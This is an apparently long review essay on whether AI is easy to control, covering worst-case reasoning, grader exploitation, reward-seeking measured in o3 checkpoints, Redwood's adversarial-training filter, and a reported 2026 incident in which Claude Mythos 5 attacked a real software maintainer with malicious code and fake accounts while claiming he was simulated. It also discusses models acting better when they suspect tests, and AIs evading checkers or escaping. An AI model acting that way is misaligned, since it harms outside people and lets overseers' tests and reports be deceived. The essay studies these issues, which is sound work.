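In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can only set examples and give rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. If parents could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Developers have this kind of access to an AI. They can read every weight, adjust the weights by gradient descent, control what the AI perceives, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly.

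Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes a stronger claim from the essay: if an AI secretly planned to kill its developers, gradient descent would notice and make this less likely. The reason is that training could turn the circuitry behind the plan into something that improves performance. In its simplest form, gradient descent changes each weight w as follows:

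new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the AI's loss on the training data, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w measures how the loss responds to a slight change in w. If the plan makes the AI perform worse in training, this rule weakens it. If the plan has no effect on the AI's behaviour in training, slight changes to the weights behind it may not change the loss, in which case ∂L/∂w is zero and the rule leaves those weights unchanged. Belrose and Pope's argument therefore requires a path of small improvements from the plan to something more useful. Such a path may often exist, especially in a network with little spare capacity, but a worst-case argument can't assume that it always does.

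Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as brains do, points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects this is because the brain edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so the example is more relevant to brain-like AI than to language models. He also argues that resetting an experiment would help less with an AI that learns continuously, because its weights would keep changing and earlier results might no longer apply. Belrose denied that the essay depends on future AI resembling language models, and said its arguments hold for a very wide range of systems as long as developers can optimize the weights directly. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, agreed that access has advantages but doubted some of the essay's claims about training.

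Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, agrees that having the weights is a reason for hope, but sees a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them. Byrnes gives the example that aircraft designers can probably explain fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch to the left in thin air, but explaining why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana" could take decades of work. Anthropic's recent shift from full explanations to partial tools gives some support to both sides.

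Access to a model's internals does not count against the research heuristic, because ELK and ARC's later work also rely on it. It matters much more for the deployment criterion. If developers can look inside a model and easily repeat experiments, they could learn more from tests about how it would behave with a real chance of taking over than MIRI concedes. They would still need to know that the model could not tell a staged opportunity from a real one, or that they would recognize the difference in its internals. Soares also repeats MIRI's point that nobody can retry after a fatal mistake.

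Belrose and Pope use these advantages to support a risk estimate, which doesn't by itself imply a rule about deployment. Their introduction, quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, also claims that instilling human values in an AI would be easy even if it thought too fast for people to supervise it directly. Access would help developers instill those values, but they would still need to know which values the AI had learned.

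### Failures that somebody went looking for

Pope argues that jailbreaks are weak evidence of how chatbots behave the rest of the time. In 2023, ChatGPT did roughly what OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. The prompter was searching for a failure, and ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would let it misbehave. In another essay, Pope compares the contest between developers and users to ping-pong. Each side controls the model in turn, and a ball that reverses direction when players hit it has no inner tendency to do so.

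A talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, shows how far ordinary performance and performance under attack can differ. A paper at a leading security conference had presented a defence for image classifiers. The defended classifier was right 92% of the time on ordinary images, but after Carlini reversed the direction of the attack, a change of one character, it was right only 5% of the time under attack. If attackers supply a fraction q of the images, then

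Accuracy = (1 − q) × 92% + q × 5%

Accuracy is still about 91% when attackers supply 1% of the images, but it falls below 49% when they supply half. The same classifier could therefore be very good at sorting holiday photographs and nearly useless for spotting forged ones.

Pope is therefore right that a failure found by searching isn't a measure of typical behaviour. This is a good argument against applying a worst-case deployment criterion to minor harms. It would be unreasonable to ban a chatbot because someone could trick it into an insult after a week of trying. The argument is much weaker where a single success could help someone make a biological weapon. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025) draws six lessons from cybersecurity for training language models to be safe, and predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers have more principled defences. Pope could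 accept this, because he agrees that models in public use face adversaries. He denies only that giving an AI good values also involves an adversary.

Pope's point limits what people can infer from rare failures, but researchers still have reason to look for them. A jailbreak that no ordinary user would stumble on may still reveal how a safeguard works.

Pope also argues that good values can't require perfect resistance to attack, because people don't have it. Extreme pain or starvation could make anyone act badly. But people don't want to be tortured into betraying their principles, and they take steps to avoid it. Pope thinks it would be much easier to create an AI that avoids whatever would corrupt its values than one that nothing could corrupt.

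### Plans that need a perfect judge

Turner develops a similar idea into a criticism of how people design safe AI. Many proposals have an "actor" that suggests plans and a "grader" that scores them, with the actor aiming for the highest score. The AI in Christiano's example, which fakes the camera images to please its raters, works like this. For each plan,

Score = true value + the grader's error

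An actor that searches for the plan with the highest score is also searching for plans that the grader has badly overrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of plans grows. Suppose one plan in a million completely fools the grader. Someone who considers five plans has a 0.0005% chance of finding one, but an AI that searches ten million should find about ten.

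Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose she makes him care about how highly she would rate his plans. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and overrates plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he discovers that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would get a rating of ten million, when good plans normally get eight or nine. If she instead makes him care about working hard, he may still make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool her or himself. For example, when he predicts that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in maths, he walks away.

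In Turner's view, the demand for a flawless grader comes from a bad design. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He notes elsewhere that a superintelligent actor would exploit its grader even if the task were only to play tic-tac-toe, which suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the main difficulty. Values themselves can be imperfect and still work. Someone who loves sweets because of thousands of small habits will still love them after losing one, such as salivating at the word "candy".

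This is compatible with assuming the worst in research. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. Much as a breaker would, he rejected a whole family of proposals for that reason, including making an AI aim for whatever a truthful ELK reporter would approve. He objects when builders respond, as they often do, by keeping the design and trying to perfect the grader.

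One critic replied that Turner was really objecting to simple graders, since a grader that compares each plan with a billion examples could lose a few and still work. Another critic pointed out that a powerful AI's plans are strongly selected for something, whatever goes on inside it, so every proposal needs a reason to expect that selection to favour good outcomes. If a grader is bad enough, the AI will manipulate it, and if the AI's own values are bad enough, it will fight people for resources. Turner agrees that a superintelligence that cared mainly about paperclips would be fatal, and that his account of how training could instil the right values leaves some questions open.

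His argument still holds as advice about design despite these replies, but it gives developers no reason to relax a deployment criterion. They would still have to show that training had produced the boy who cares about the work. Both versions of the boy behave well at first, so developers can't tell them apart by their good behaviour, just as they can't tell the two reporters in ELK apart by asking easy questions.

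### What a low estimate would permit

It is unclear whether Pope, Belrose or Turner has changed their mind since these texts, but other optimists have continued the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. This is a fair objection to a confident forecast of extinction, but it is weaker against the deployment criterion, which puts the burden of proof on developers.

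Experience since 2023 has partly supported the optimists. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, which is the trend Pope expected. But the post adds that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes, and that resistance to attack is not fully solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* includes a warning that alignment has so far been "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. How reassuring the trend is depends on how similar later systems will be to the ones people have tested.

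Even the optimists' estimates are high by the standards of most safety rules. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and is ten times the limit for someone who tolerates a risk of 0.1%. Transformer makes a similar point about Dalrymple. He thinks current models are more aligned than he anticipated, but his range for the existential risk from AI starts at 5%, which could still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces.

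Some critics think 1% is much too low. A commenter under Byrnes's post wrote that an estimate below 1% would need a concrete proposal for keeping AI aligned as it gets smarter, and an argument that the proposal would work. Byrnes goes further and says he would expect an AI takeover even if the technical problem were easy to solve, because some people would still build ruthlessly ambitious AI out of greed, curiosity or a belief that it was harmless. Belrose answered that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AI should be able to do the same with rogue AI. That depends on the good AI being strong enough and arriving in time, which easy alignment would make more likely but not guarantee.

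So an optimist who rejects a strict deployment rule also has to argue that the rule would do too much harm or that a risk of this size is acceptable. Pope has made the first argument. He thinks AI naturally concentrates power in large organizations, and that regulation could make this better or worse. A pause that affected all the leading labs equally would probably let smaller competitors catch up, while one that affected only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. This concern would apply however easy or hard alignment is.

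## Which reasons for assuming the worst imply that the worst is likely

Pope treats the security mindset as a prediction about how hard alignment will be. Some people who assume the worst do mean it as a prediction, but others would agree that the scenario they are working on will probably never happen. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that researchers often confuse their reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will, and admits that he had done so himself a few days earlier. He lists six such reasons, which call for very different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

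| Reason for assuming the worst | Does it imply that a bad outcome is likely? | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | Yes, if a bad option exists and the optimizer can find it | It would be a strange action, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Yes | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about how common bad outcomes are |
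| You want a general solution | No | Perhaps, but a solution that works here will probably work everywhere |
| Your work counts most in bad worlds | No | Perhaps, but this is where extra work makes the most difference |
| Many small risks add up | Not for any one of them, though the total may be high | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the others |
| People underestimate difficulty | Yes, at least that things will go worse than planned | Look at how similar projects turned out |

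Shlegeris mentions the last reason briefly, crediting it to Ryan Greenblatt, but doesn't reply to it, so the reply in the table is just the natural one.

Mary Phuong, who also helped with the post, proposed sorting the reasons under two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus your efforts on the worlds where they do? Optimization against you, a space full of bad outcomes and a general tendency to be too optimistic bear on the first question. The wish to find a general solution and to do the most good bears on the second, which is about what to work on rather than how likely it is. Small risks that add up can bear on either. A strict deployment rule needs some claim that the danger is real, so only an answer to the first question can support one.

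### Adversaries and bad luck

Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. Perhaps only a tiny share of all possible actions would be disastrous and also get past them. Shlegeris thinks this rarity is little reassurance, because the AI is searching for exactly those actions. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people in such a situation need systems that they can strongly argue are infallible. Someone who disputes that disaster is likely has to argue that nothing is selecting for bad actions, or that disastrous actions the checkers would miss don't exist or are too hard to find.

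Shlegeris and Yudkowsky disagree about timing. Shlegeris puts less weight than Yudkowsky on the possibility that an AI becomes so intelligent during training that it uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. He expects a misaligned AI to wait until its developers connect it to the internet, which they will want to do to make money. If he is right, a safety condition that applies at deployment would usually be early enough. Yudkowsky wants the condition to cover training.

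A commenter under the post pointed out that ordinary software users are optimizers but aren't hostile. They rarely want to break the software, but they are trying to get things done, and optimization tends to find corner cases. In linear programming, the best solution nearly always lies at a literal corner of the permitted region.

Even without an adversary, a bad outcome is likely if most of the possible outcomes are bad. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more paths to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for its own purposes, than to robust alignment. If most of the models that training could find are bad, it will probably find a bad one, even though it isn't aimed at producing deceptive models. On this view, the risk depends on the proportion of bad models. If half of the models that training might find were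 aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving, whereas an adversary choosing the model would need only one bad one to exist.

### Solving the hardest version first

Shlegeris illustrates wanting a general solution with a cryptographer who assumes that someone is always eavesdropping. Even if no scheme works under that assumption, the cryptographer learns that privacy requires some other way to ensure nobody is listening.

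Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. They look for methods cheap enough to compete with unsafe ones, as they would need to if countries and companies didn't coordinate at all, though many of them don't believe coordination will fail so completely. Some work on "relaxed adversarial training", which would train a model on descriptions of situations where it might misbehave, without anyone having to construct those situations in full. They assume that they have no tools for looking inside the model. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't rely on them.

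The mathematics behind this is short. A system's average loss can't be greater than its largest loss, so

Average-case loss of A ≤ worst-case loss of A

and a system that is acceptable in the worst case is acceptable on average, whatever the probabilities are. The reverse doesn't hold.

A serious objection to a pessimistic assumption is that it makes the problem impossible. In machine learning, for example, no method can make good predictions if the data may follow any pattern. Shlegeris's reply allows for this objection, since he would keep the assumption only until someone convinced him that it made the problem impossible. One commenter said that most worst-case assumptions do make the problem impossible, and expected many assumptions based on experiments to remain true up to human-level AI.

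Another commenter answered that a learner can still aim for low "regret" in the worst case, which means doing nearly as well as the best strategy from some given set would have done. The commenter hoped that a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner is a similarly sensible goal, though it remains to be seen whether anyone can achieve it. So a researcher has to choose carefully what to assume the worst about, because assuming the worst about everything at once may leave nothing to work on.

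### Where extra work makes the most difference

Shlegeris's argument about marginal impact uses a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Let a be the amount of progress on alignment and d the difficulty of the problem, measured in the same units. Then

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If P is the probability of success, one can differentiate this with respect to a to find how much a little extra progress adds:

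Value of extra progress = P × (1 − P)

The formula gives the same result if P is the probability of doom, because swapping P and 1 − P doesn't change it. The value is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. An extra 0.1 units of progress therefore lowers the probability of doom by about 2.5 percentage points if that probability was 50%, but by only 0.1 points if it was 1% or 99%. The effect is small at both extremes because there is little left to prevent when doom is very unlikely, and a small improvement is rarely enough to prevent doom when it is almost certain.

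If nobody knows how hard the problem is, and each research project helps in only one kind of world, a project's value is the probability of that world times P × (1 − P). For example, an optimistic researcher might put the overall probability of doom at about 13%, and a pessimistic one at about 87%.

| World | P(doom) in that world | Optimist: probability of the world | Optimist: value of work on it | Pessimist: probability of the world | Pessimist: value of work on it |
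|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 80% | 0.008 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Middling | 50% | 15% | 0.0375 | 15% | 0.0375 |
| Hard | 99% | 5% | 0.0005 | 80% | 0.008 |

The optimist and the pessimist should both work on the middling world, though neither thinks it is likely, because the optimist expects a better world and the pessimist a worse one. Shlegeris thinks the optimist's reasoning explains why prominent researchers with a P(doom) well below 50% often study scenarios worse than they expect. We can infer little about these researchers' forecasts from their choice of topic, since the pessimist would choose the same one.

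Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives the pessimist's side of the argument. Coral, the security professional, thinks a project that is careless about security has so little chance of building a secure system that small improvements to the project aren't worth her time. Someone who agrees with MIRI that the risk is above 90% therefore can't use marginal impact as a reason to study even worse cases. Yudkowsky has to justify his own worst-case thinking differently, and he does so mostly by claiming that a powerful AI will be optimizing against people.

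Even for the optimist, this argument recommends working on bad worlds but not on the worst one, the hard world, where work has almost no value in the table. The recommendation also depends on what other people are working on. A commenter noted that if many people already work on the 50% worlds and nobody works on the 90% ones, a newcomer should probably choose the 90% ones. Extra progress at 90% is worth 0.09, a little over a third of its value at 50%, so the newcomer would do better at 90% if being first made the work three times as productive. The commenter also suspected that the 10% worlds are more tractable than the 50% ones, and pointed out that many ideas are useful in all of them. Nobody has measured the curve, so the formula is better for explaining why reasonable people study unlikely scenarios than for ranking projects.

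### Twelve services that each work 95% of the time

A terrorist might join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't consider this very likely, but he thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible, and that some people should spend their time trying to prevent them all. He calls this work "Murphyjitsu".

Whether such a list amounts to a forecast depends on how probable each scenario is. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 0.1% probability, the probability that at least one happens is about 9.5%, compared with about 1% if each has a 0.01% probability. People are bad at telling such small probabilities apart, but the difference between the totals could easily change the decision to deploy a system.

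A commenter who had worked at a mortgage startup gave a more ordinary example. The company's app depended on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each works exactly 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole app works

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

of the time. For the app to work 95% of the time, each service would have to work about 99.6% of the time. Nobody was attacking the company, and no single service was bad.

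The app would work more often if its services failed together. If all twelve always went down at the same time, it would still work 95% of the time. But when safeguards back one another up, like Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys, shared failures make it more likely that all of them fail. Anyone who adds up small risks from AI therefore has to know how likely each failure is and whether a catastrophe requires one or several.

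### Whether a gap exists and how often training goes wrong

Shlegeris wrote the post in response to the mistake of confusing an AI with the process that trains it. A misaligned AI will look for a way past its developers' safeguards, so closing only some of the gaps achieves very little. Gradient descent, however, has no goal of causing harm. A rare misaligned model that could pass every test and then kill everyone can't look for gaps unless training produces it, so the danger depends on how likely training is to do that.

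A simplified formula keeps the two apart:

Probability of catastrophe = f × g

Here f is the probability that training produces a misaligned model, and g is the probability that such a model finds at least one gap in the safeguards. Suppose f is 2% and there are ten gaps, each of which the model has an independent 90% chance of finding. Then g is almost exactly 1, and the risk is about 2%. Closing nine of the ten gaps only reduces g to 0.9 and the risk to 1.8%. Halving f through better training, with all ten gaps still open, reduces the risk to 1%.

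Worst-case reasoning therefore suits g much better than f. In the builder-breaker game, a rare bad model may be reason enough to reject a method, but its existence is not evidence that training will produce it. Some safety evaluators set f aside by assuming that the model is hostile and checking whether the safeguards would hold.

The correction is easy to take too far, because training favours models that score well rather than sampling at random from all possible models. Behaviour that is extremely rare at the start of training can become common by the end if it earns more reward, so estimating f requires knowing what training selects for.

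### What training selects for

In the simplest model of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of a trait by a fixed factor. Suppose a trait appears in one output in a million and its odds rise by 50% each round. After 35 rounds, it appears in about 59% of outputs. If the trait earns no more reward than the alternatives, it stays at one in a million, and if it never appears, selection can't make it more common.

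Training can make a trait more common even if developers didn't mean to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on a very small artificial system that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended on the quality of the action, and the experimenters varied how strongly an unrelated trait correlated with quality. The reward function stayed the same, but the trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when the correlation was negative.

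People worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that. The grader is usually an automated process that scores outputs. In most training tasks it rewards what the developers intended, so a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how far the model follows its beliefs about the grader. Stating in a prompt what the grader rewards would have been less informative, because a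 capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
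|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices such as which kind of loop to use. During training, the models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

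This is better evidence about f than any argument that a reward-seeking model could exist, because a training run produced these versions and the tendency grew during the run. It doesn't contradict Pope's view that rewards strengthen whatever ways of thinking led to them, since thinking about the grader may be one of those ways. But breaking a promise to finish some code is very different from trying to take over the world, and these versions lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. The invented documents also seem to have made models more honest overall. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often after reading them than before, so the difference between copies is more informative than either percentage alone.

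The effect did not appear when vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 4 December 2026). This was one person's course project on one model, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces the effect.

Theory suggests that more varied training tasks might make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with behaviours that score well without any thought about reward. In the model, enough task variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. The boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and task variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. An intuitive explanation is that working out what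 the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind.

A day before the Olmo result, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) set out a more general framework. The paper, by Teun van der Weij and others, including Shlegeris, gives a formula for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which the team checked on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. That is awkward for developers, because varied training is also an obvious way to make a model generally useful. The work builds on Shlegeris's 2021 correction, with the team measuring what makes a bad model common instead of asking whether one could exist.

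### An attack on a real software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

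Nobody had asked the model to attack the maintainer, and there is no sign that it wanted to hurt anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) think the most likely motive was finishing the task. They simulated the situation and added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

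The model often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. This fits the commenter's remark about software users, because a system that is only trying to finish a job can still find loopholes in a rule, including loopholes in its own reasons for obeying it.

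The team built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them to find out how common the behaviour was. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the team recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
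| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A rate of 60% is too high to dismiss as a rare result found only by searching for it, though it applies to exercises modelled on the original incident and not to ordinary use. The results for newer Claude models are much better. A fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be excellent news if it reflected a change in the model's values, and it would support the view that developers can correct such faults once they have seen them. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped due to practical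 obstacles that a more capable model might get past.

But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed that the targets were real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

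Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Its measured attack rate would be 1%. In real work, the rate would be 10% if the model never mistook the work for a test. Counting bad behaviour in tests is a good way to estimate how common it is in real work only if the model behaves the same in both.

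## Two attempts at worst-case reliability and how their results were read

A worst-case test can mislead people about how a system behaves in use, even when the system is far too simple to recognize a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, learned this from a project that Christiano had proposed. The team wanted a text filter that would never let a description of an injury through. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues including Shlegeris, reported the results in 2022.

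### A filter for fictional injuries

One language model, the generator, took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe someone being injured. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold, and the generator wrote another. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because people can usually recognize an injury when they read about one but would struggle to define one completely.

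The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages and then put it through three rounds of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them:

1. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier considered safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
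3. Contractors rewrote existing passages using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

To measure the failure rate on ordinary inputs, the team had people label 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
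| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made the filter about twice as hard to beat but did not improve it on ordinary text. Its low failure rate on ordinary text was largely due to a cautious threshold, which rejected anything that scored above about 0.2%. The filter discarded more than half of the generator's sentences, including many harmless ones, but readers liked what remained almost as much as the unfiltered text.

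Two misses are compatible with the filter missing anything from about 0.01% to 0.3% of injuries, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the true rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than one injury in a million would take about three million injuries with no misses. At the rate injuries occurred in the sample, people would have to label more than 120 million passages to find that many. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 passages at about $10,000, so this larger test would cost about $40 million.

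Christiano had hoped for ten or more "nines" of reliability, where ten nines means one miss in ten billion. The measured reliability was about three nines. Ziegler and colleagues knew they could not measure reliability anywhere near the original goal, so they also timed people trying to break the filter.

### "Too positive"

Redwood's first announcement presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment. One reader, who had hoped the project would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, asked whether it had worked. The reader wrote that doubling the effort needed to find a failure was a real gain, but that the first doubling was probably the easiest. Ziegler replied that he had hoped for more too.

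The team later wrote that the tone of the announcement had been "too positive" and that it regretted giving a misleading impression, and it added a notice to the original post. The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short of that goal.

The paper had reported that the final classifier's failures tended to be milder, based on one researcher's ratings of ten failures for each classifier. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man dies instantly and gruesomely. The final classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

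The team had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to something violent that had happened the day before. The training data therefore contained few of the worst failures. The team had also updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

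More worryingly, the team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs that a contractor had tampered with a passage. Such a filter would be stricter on text that looks like an attack but no more reliable on other text. This would inflate its results, much as recognizing tests may have inflated those of the newer Claude models, though the filter had no awareness of being tested.

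The project doesn't prove that adversarial training fails, either. The team pointed out that its own mistakes could explain the weak results. A commenter showed that GPT-3 could recognize the gruesome death if asked to go through the passage step by step. Someone replying on the project's behalf said this was unsurprising, because the passage had been built to fool a different model. To compare the two models, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took.

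Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents the project as a direct test of whether an AI can learn, from a reasonable number of examples, the boundaries of what people want, a question that researchers had mostly debated as philosophy. A small classifier that often failed because it didn't understand the story offers only limited evidence on such a broad question. According to the essay itself, such failures should disappear by the time AI is clever enough to be dangerous.

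Redwood's team drew a similar distinction. Its filter could fail by accident, whereas taking over a data centre and deceiving its operators requires skill. An AI with that skill should also be able to refrain, so the team wanted future tasks in which only a competent model could cause the "catastrophe". The team moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, and Redwood appears to have later dropped most of its work on adversarial training.

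Whether the filter was good enough depends on what it would be used for. If a story website generated a million sentences a day, with injuries as common as in the test, about 24,500 sentences would contain an injury and the filter would miss about 20 of them. That might be acceptable for a website, but not if each miss meant a catastrophe. Someone attacking the filter with Redwood's tool could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before adversarial training. The time needed to find one failure would have to double about twelve more times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

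The project was still useful as research. It gave people a faster way to find failures, and it showed how a team could make an attack twice as hard without reducing failures on ordinary text. Neither result would justify trusting the filter with anything dangerous.

### Attackers that no real system faces

Researchers in the much larger field of adversarial examples had already argued about what their worst-case tests were for. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model err. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that they could make a neural network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice, and many papers proposing defences followed.

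Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers that cited security as their motivation studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image that the classifier would normally handle and may alter it only slightly.

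Real attackers seldom face such a limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier and more reliable than changing it imperceptibly. Signs also blow over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Pirates who stream a boxing match can crop or visibly distort the picture, since their viewers will put up with it. Spammers can write a message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make an imperceptible change and couldn't find a compelling example.

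They also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. Many defences increased the number of ordinary mistakes, which made this attack more likely to succeed. A defence can therefore improve security against one attacker while reducing it against another.

Even the usual score is only partly a worst-case measure. Let x be an image with correct label y, f the classifier, L its loss, and D(x, x′) the distance between the original image and an altered one, x′. If the attacker may move the image by less than ε, then

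Adversarial loss = the average, over images x, of the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

The maximum covers every permitted change to an image, but the average is over ordinary images, so a classifier could score very well and still fail badly on a few of those images. Gilmer and his co-authors point out that a high score is therefore not a worst-case guarantee.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author and the inventor of generative adversarial networks, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the number of possible errors mattered less for security than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. In his view, assuming there is never an attacker is usually too optimistic, and assuming there always is one is too pessimistic. He thought people should choose between ordinary accuracy and robustness by estimating the conditions in which they will use the system.

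### Other reasons to test the worst case

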